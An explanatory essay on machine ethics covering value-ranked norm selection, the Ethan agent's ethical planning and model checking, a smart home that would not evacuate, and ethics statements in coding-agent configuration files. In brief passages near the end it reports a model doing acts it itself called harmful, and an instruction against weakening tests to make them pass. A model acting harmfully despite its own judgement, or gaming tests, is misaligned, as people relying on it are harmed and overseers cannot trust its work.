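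### From numbers to rankings

Later work by the same group changed how values affect the choice of norms. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) let the authority leave some values unranked against each other and state how strongly each norm promotes a value. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) criticised that approach in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, arguing that people find such strengths hard to judge and that turning preferences into numbers invites errors and bias.

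"Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?" also shows that the points can contradict the ranking they are based on. In a larger version of the border example, a passport check, a security check and a customs form earn one point each for safety. Their total of 3 beats the 2 points for free crossing, even though the authority ranked free movement first. This happens because the formula gives each value more points than all the lower values combined, but counts a lower value again for every norm that supports it.

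The 2020 method uses only which values each norm promotes and how the values rank. It first ranks the norms, placing any norm that promotes the top value above all those that don't. It then compares sets by how many top-ranked norms they contain, and looks at the next rank only to break a tie. Free crossing alone has one top-ranked norm and the three safety rules have none, so the method chooses free crossing. The solver still needs numbers, but they now follow from the ranking. Free crossing gets a weight of 7 and each of the six safety norms gets 1, so all six together could not outweigh it. This version also declares free crossing incompatible with every other norm, which rules out {n1, n4}, a set that was previously allowed.

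Under a strict ranking that puts free movement above safety, no gain in safety can justify even a small loss of free movement. If two values rank equally, the earlier bias returns because every norm counts the same, so the three safety rules outweigh free crossing by three to one. Whoever drafts the list of candidates can then influence the result by proposing more compatible rules for a favoured value.

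### Who supplies the rankings and costs

Judged by Dignum and colleagues' checklist, the method does well on traceability, because anyone with the inputs can recompute the result and see which constraint excluded a norm. It can also handle change, since Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues show how to add norms already in force, either by fixing their variables at 1 so that they must stay or by letting them compete with the new candidates. For example, n1 is excluded if an existing passport control rule must stay, but replaces that rule if it may be removed and free crossing costs nothing. The method is weakest on measurability, because the score measures how well a set of norms fits the inputs, and the inputs could be poor.

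Opinion surveys are one possible source. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) returned to numerical scores and tested them on the 2017 European Values Study. They weighted two values, religiosity and permissiveness, by the shares of people in each country who did and didn't consider religion important. They judged adoption by same-sex couples using each group's answers on whether such couples are as good parents as other couples, converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

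In Sweden the religious 31% averaged 0.44 and the other 69% averaged 0.61, so permitting adoption scored 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The Czech Republic scored 0.07 and Albania −0.62. The method therefore recommended permitting adoption in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting it in Albania. Albania's result depended more on what people took the two values to imply than on how they ranked them. Its non-religious respondents averaged −0.58, so the recommendation would have been the same if the ranking had been reversed.

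Serramia and colleagues offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that their approach is utilitarian. But it shows how a majority's attitudes can lead to a ban on what a minority does. Equality was not among the values, and nothing in the calculation protects the couples. A government could protect them by fixing the relevant norm at 1 before running the solver, as with norms already in force, but it would need some other way to decide that they should have that right.

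A single ranking may also represent nobody well. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) used data from 876 people whom the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had consulted about energy policy. Their method limits how far an agreement may depart from each participant's own views and lets groups form within those limits. At a moderate tolerance, the participants split into eight groups. One group's favourite policy, making the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country, ranked last in another group.

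The number of groups depends heavily on tolerance, from 45 at the strictest setting to one at the loosest. The researchers derived the tolerance limits from the data instead of asking people how far they would compromise. The disagreement still matters to a designer. A municipality might offer different policies in different districts, and a care robot could follow its household's preferences, but a border needs one set of rules for everyone who crosses it.

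If an agent learned values from people's choices, people would not have to rank their values themselves, though the learned ranking would still reflect whoever took part. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) separates what a value means in a particular domain from how a person combines several values into an overall preference. The Albanian result suggests that both need investigating.

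Juan Pavón, a computer scientist in Madrid, argued at the thematic day for involving stakeholders throughout a system's life. He drew on responsible research and innovation, which brings the people affected by a technology into its development. He warned that stakeholders use different languages and concepts, that local and global perspectives differ, and that individual preferences may diverge from social ones. Somebody also has to allocate responsibility for each step, from specification to testing and use. A solver can't remove these difficulties, because they arise before anyone can write down a ranking or a cost.

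Even with an agreed ranking, a norm may not promote the value attached to it. The border example depends on the assumption that filling in a form makes people safer. Tristan de Wildt, of Delft University of Technology, described a way to examine such assumptions for energy systems, where the public often resists new infrastructure. He combines agent-based modelling, which simulates interactions among many people with different characteristics, with the capability approach, which judges an arrangement by what people are able to do. The simulation estimates whether a business model leaves people able to act in ways that fulfil their values, and a design counts as more acceptable if it protects their opportunities to do so.

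A similar simulation of the border could compare how many dangerous travellers each rule stops and how many harmless ones it delays. The results would depend on how realistically the modeller described the travellers, but an authority could check that description against records from real borders, which it can't do when someone simply declares that n4 supports safety.

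## Building ethical reasoning into an agent and checking it

After people agree on a ranking of norms, engineers still have to write a program that applies it, and someone has to check the program. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, did both on a small scale with Ethan, a prototype language for programming unmanned aircraft. Dignum and colleagues cite a later paper on this work as their example of a system that has to reason outside limits people set in advance.

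### How Ethan chooses a plan

An Ethan program is a BDI agent, which chooses actions from explicitly represented beliefs, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). The beliefs can be incomplete or wrong. A programmer supplies a library of plans, each with conditions that the agent's beliefs must meet before it can use the plan. Dennis and colleagues assume that these ordinary plans are ethical, because engineers have already verified that they follow the Rules of the Air, the regulations for pilots. The agent does no ethical reasoning in normal flight.

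Ethical reasoning starts when the agent has no applicable plan or has tried one that didn't work. The agent then sends a separate planner its goal and the ethical concerns that matter in the current phase of flight. The phase matters because moving ten metres to the left could hurt someone when the aircraft is on the ground but may be harmless in the air. The planner generates new plans and labels each one with the concerns it might violate.

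The agent compares these plans using an ethical policy, which ranks the concerns by how bad it is to violate each one. It prefers the plan whose gravest concern at risk is less grave. If two plans tie, it prefers the one that violates fewer concerns of that rank. If they still tie, it moves down to the next rank.

In one scenario, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, runway lights are on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner produces three routes.

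| Route | Concerns at risk, with their ranks | Gravest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | 3 |
| Straight on | Manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. The tie-break matters in another scenario, where the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. Landing in a field with people in it violates a concern of rank 5, so the agent rejects that option first. Landing on an empty road or in a field with power lines puts critical infrastructure at risk (rank 4), but that field also has objects on the ground that the aircraft could hit (rank 3), so the agent lands on the road.

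A program that only vetoed unethical plans would have no plan left in either scenario. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons vetoes any lethal action that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers generally credit the governor as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. A veto makes sense for a weapon, which can usually hold its fire, but an aircraft without brakes will hit something whichever plan it follows.

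Ethan ignores how likely a harm is and how large it would be. If the staff member stood so far away that the aircraft had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting him, turning right would still carry the label "people", and the agent would turn left even if doing so was certain to damage the lights. It would also treat a collision with a two-seater and a collision with an airliner as equally bad. Dennis and Fisher list severity and uncertainty among the open challenges for the field. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* summarises later work in which researchers calculated the probability that a person would fall into a hole despite a robot's efforts to intercept them. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues argue that a machine should also take uncertainty into account when it plans a whole sequence of actions.

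The agent's choice also depends on how the planner labels each option. For the prototype, the researchers hard-coded a stand-in planner for each scenario. In this one, the planner gave the left turn an airport hardware label but not the right turn, although there are runway lights on both sides. That makes no difference while someone is standing on the right. If nobody were there, the two turns would be equally bad, but the missing label would make the agent prefer the right one. According to Dennis and Fisher, other ethical reasoning systems have the same weakness, because the case studies for those systems either gather evidence in very simple ways or start with it already supplied.

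### What the model checker proved

Ethan's creators based it on Gwendolen, an agent language that already had a model checker. Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a model of a system to see whether a stated property always holds. They applied it to a third scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but this fails because the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers three options: a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2); a return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4); and an emergency landing, which risks the same collision and also violates two lesser concerns. The agent tries the left turn, and if that fails it returns to base.

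In the check, the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, and each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues verified four properties, one for each concern. Each property holds if, whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates that concern, every plan it hasn't yet tried violates something at least as grave. For example, if the agent believes its chosen plan risks a collision with an aircraft, all the untried plans must risk one too. Checking each property explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

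This proves that the agent obeys its policy, given what it believes. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) include the same qualification in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, writing that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof doesn't cover sensor or planner errors.

The proof also doesn't show that the policy is right. For example, the 2013 paper's program listing for the brake failure prints the ranks in reverse, with the agent's own aircraft at 4 and the manned aircraft at 1. This is presumably a slip, since the paper reports a left turn. But under the comparison rule, an agent with those ranks would continue straight into the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its policy.

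Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2013 that it "remains open" how well the approach scales. The check needed only 54 states because the three plans and their labels were fixed. Dennis also describes a more thorough check, which leaves the plans anonymous and tries every combination of concerns they could violate. Three plans and four concerns give (2⁴)³ = 4,096 combinations, while six plans and eight concerns give about 281 trillion. A model checker can treat many combinations as equivalent, so the running time need not grow as fast as the number of combinations, but a realistic policy would be much harder to check than these examples.

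Engineers can at least do the checking before the aircraft flies. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends BDI agents because the same model checker can examine their actual program code off-line, without slowing the agent down. A policy that changes during use is harder to check. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reported that model checkers could not then handle dynamic change in real time.

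### The smart home that would not evacuate

A proof of obedience can't show that a policy is right. Dennis and Fisher argued in 2024 that having the people affected read and approve the policy isn't enough either, using a failure from their own work on a smart home. The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology about when an act with both good and bad effects is permissible.

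In the example, there is a fire at night. The home can switch on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People will leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see the way out, which at night requires the lights. Having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe is worth 10. Doing both is therefore worth 9 in total, yet the home would not evacuate anyone. Dennis and Fisher trace this to the rule that a bad effect may not be the means to a good one, since having the lights on counts as a bad effect and is how people get out.

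The principle as implemented has five conditions. The table applies all five to the printed example, counting any value the example doesn't list as 0.

| Condition | Lights and evacuation, at night | Evacuation alone, by day |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | Met (0) | Met (0) |
| No intended effect is bad | Failed: lights on is intended (−1) | Met: leaving is worth 0 |
| Some intended effect is good | Failed: leaving is worth 0, lights −1 | Failed: leaving is worth 0 |
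| No bad effect is the means to a good one | Failed: lights lead to safety | Met: no bad effects |
| The total is positive | Met (9) | Met (10) |

The night-time evacuation fails three conditions. It fails the second because the model lists the lights being on as the intended effect of switching them on. It fails the third because the intended effect of an evacuation is that people leave the house, while the model gives a positive value only to their being safe. On that reading, the home would not evacuate people in daylight either. Dennis and Fisher printed a simplified version of their model, so the full one may not have this second fault, but the fault is as easy to overlook as the first.

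The researchers could not at first agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate, later effect of the lights being on, so that the lights themselves are neutral. That would satisfy the second and fourth conditions, and listing safety as an intended effect would satisfy the third. But the fire, the electricity and the people stay the same, so the home's decision depends on how an engineer modelled the chain of causes. Few residents would think to question that model when asked to approve a list of values.

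Dennis and Fisher therefore want to check both whether the program correctly applies its ethical theory, as they did with the four aircraft properties, and whether the theory gives acceptable answers in particular scenarios. For the second kind of check, they tried to verify that the home always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day. They also checked that an aircraft making an emergency landing would use a public road only if no empty field was available. Scenario checks only cover cases that somebody has thought of and whose answers people agree on, but a shared list of these checks would be a practical first step towards a certificate.

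### Models trained on written values

Ethan and the smart home both use a top-down design, which Dignum and colleagues expected in 2018 to remain the main approach. They wrote that for the foreseeable future people could not teach machines abstract concepts such as dignity, and machines could not understand them. They also expected general rules to guide machines' ethical decisions heavily "for some time", and wanted any certificate to be based on the nature of those rules.

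The forecast about teaching has not held up well. AI companies now describe the values they want in ordinary language and use the text to shape their models' behaviour. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised its guidance around five values, including honesty and care, reasoning that more capable models need judgement where instructions run out. It is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. It says Claude should treat users with basic dignity even when the business deploying it instructs otherwise.

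A language model can explain why reading a patient's notes aloud in a waiting room would offend her dignity, though nobody programmed a rule about waiting rooms. It is harder to establish whether the model understands dignity. But Dignum and colleagues also doubted that machines could make complex ethical decisions case by case, and language models can at least produce reasoned judgements about cases nobody listed in advance.

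The forecast about general rules was more accurate. The new documents consist largely of general principles, with some firm limits. Microsoft has drafted a stricter code for its own models, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Like Ethan's policy, it puts one concern strictly above others, which makes violations easier to recognise. At the time of the report, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

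These documents are a much weaker basis for a certificate than the one Dignum and colleagues had in mind. Ethan's ranking is part of the program that chooses the plan, so a model checker can trace its effect on every decision. A written value affects a language model only through training or as text in its input, and neither guarantees that the model will act on it. Dennis and Fisher say that formally verifying purely learned ethics may not currently be possible, and point to testing as an alternative.

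Those tests have to examine what a model does as well as what it says. The UK AI Security Institute (October 2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that a model often called an act harmful when asked about it separately, yet did it anyway. A model could therefore answer ethics questions correctly and still act harmfully. Scenario checks like the one for the smart home would be useful if testers put the model in the situation rather than only asking it what would be right.

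### Ethical instructions for coding agents

Developers who use AI agents to write software often add their own instructions in configuration files that the agents read. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to find statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. Such statements appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

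These figures overstate how much developers think about ethics, because Gao and colleagues counted statements by their content, regardless of why developers wrote them. For example, an instruction not to weaken tests to make them pass counts towards reliability, though it is also ordinary good engineering. Accountability was the most common principle, in 20.6% of files, while human-centred values appeared in 1.2% and human, social and environmental wellbeing in 0.6%. These last two are among the rarest principles, and they are the closest to dignity and well-being, which Dignum and colleagues use to test whether a decision is ethical.

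Many of the instructions are also far more specific than general rules. One fairness file requires the agent to translate every new label into eleven language versions, and others require text descriptions for images. The researchers read 93 fairness files closely, and none dealt with discrimination or bias. Developers seem to write down only the parts of a value that they can turn into a task, leaving out those that need judgement.

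Nobody knows how well the agents comply. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a November review of 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, points out that a sentence in a configuration file records what a team intends but does not enforce it. The review recommends backing such sentences with automatic checks where possible. For example, a script can scan every change for passwords before the agent saves it to the project's history. Only 1.4% of the files in which Gao and colleagues found ethical content were script and settings files of this kind.

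A script can't settle every choice. Cheong and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a feature and thereby decides how long the software keeps people's data. If a developer approves the change without noticing, no one has really made that decision. They suggest that teams name the kinds of choice an agent must refer to a human, and keep each change small enough for one person to read. Current practice relies more on approval beforehand than on review afterwards. Of the 95 accountability files that Gao and colleagues analysed, 57 required the agent to get approval before acting, while 15 called for a human to review what it had produced.
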